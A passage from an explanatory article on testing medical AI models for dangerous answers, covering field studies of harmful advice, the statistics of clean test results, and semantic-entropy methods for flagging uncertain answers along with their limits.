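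Another study, in 16 Kenyan clinics, found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, even though 99% of the advice matched local guidelines. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, inappropriate medication was the most common problem. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no resulting injuries, perhaps because most primary care patients recover even after imperfect treatment.

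Rare injuries are expensive to study. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 suffers a serious injury from a wrong dose, and a model would halve that. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 47,000 per group, or 94,000 patients in total. By the time a hospital had recruited that many, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

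### What 3,000 clean answers prove

A hospital will therefore rely mostly on tests of answers. The calculation for an expert panel that reads 300 answers works for any number of tests. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

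If none of 3,000 answers is dangerous, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 1,000. If one is dangerous, that limit rises to about 4.7 in 3,000, or 1 in 630.

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a hospital that asks 200 dosing questions a day, or 73,000 a year, could still get 73 dangerous answers a year despite the clean test. To lower that limit to one a year, the hospital would need about 219,000 clean answers, and someone would have to check them all.

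The tests also have to be independent and resemble the questions that staff will ask. Asking 300 questions ten times each gives less evidence than asking 3,000 different questions. Similarly, the 64 emergency responses from ChatGPT Health were about only four patients. If the developer updates the model, the old results may no longer apply.

Even when all these conditions hold, the limit is an average over questions. Suppose the model always says that one particular pair of drugs is safe together when it isn't, and that this pair comes up once in 100,000 questions. The chance that a random test of 3,000 questions includes it is

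1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.03

so 97% of such tests would miss it. The overall failure rate would be excellent, but the next patient who takes those two drugs would get the wrong answer with certainty. A hospital that stocks 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs, and 3,000 questions about different pairs would cover 0.6% of them.

Drug trials have the same weakness. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that injures 1 in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Hospitals could report wrong AI answers in the same way, if someone notices them.

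Instead of sampling questions at random, a hospital could ask the model about every serious interaction in a drug handbook, wording each question several ways. This would be a much better test of known dangers, but the software could simply look up those answers in the handbook. The model's weights are most useful for questions that no handbook covers, and those are the hardest to test because an expert has to work out each correct answer first.

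### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach is to estimate, as the model gives each answer, how likely that answer is to be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, do this by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree. In one of their examples, a model asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

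The software asks the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1 g daily" and "1000 mg a day" count as the same answer. It then calculates

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

where each p is the share of answers in one group. The metformin question for our patient with an eGFR of 38 might give these results:

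| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 mg every time | 0 | 10 |
| 1000 mg five times, 2000 mg three times, 500 mg twice | 1.03 | 5 |
| 2000 mg every time | 0 | 0 |

A hospital could send answers with high semantic entropy to a pharmacist. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of about 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for a version based only on wording. Semantic entropy should help with unstable doses like those in Hambrick and colleagues' antibiotic study.

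The third row of the table shows the method's limitation. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they state that it doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently. If an outdated dose appears on thousands of web pages, a model is likely to repeat it consistently.

Later methods reduce the computation needed or make the measurement finer, but they don't remove this problem. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations for a single answer. This avoids asking the question ten times but requires access to the model's internals. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the strict groups with degrees of similarity between answers. If the model always answers 2000 mg, both methods will tend to rate the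 answer as certain.

Models can also give consistently confident answers when the question leaves out something essential. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient's history was complete, models answered that a decision wasn't yet possible in 5.2% of cases. When it was 20% complete, this rose to just 13.8%. Similarly, a model could give ten identical answers to a metformin question that omits the patient's eGFR.

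Confidence scores can still help separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. In a study of an autonomous primary care system, also cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters above a confidence threshold and in 87.0% of those below it. The threshold excluded 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true diagnosis, but the other 17.9% were above it.
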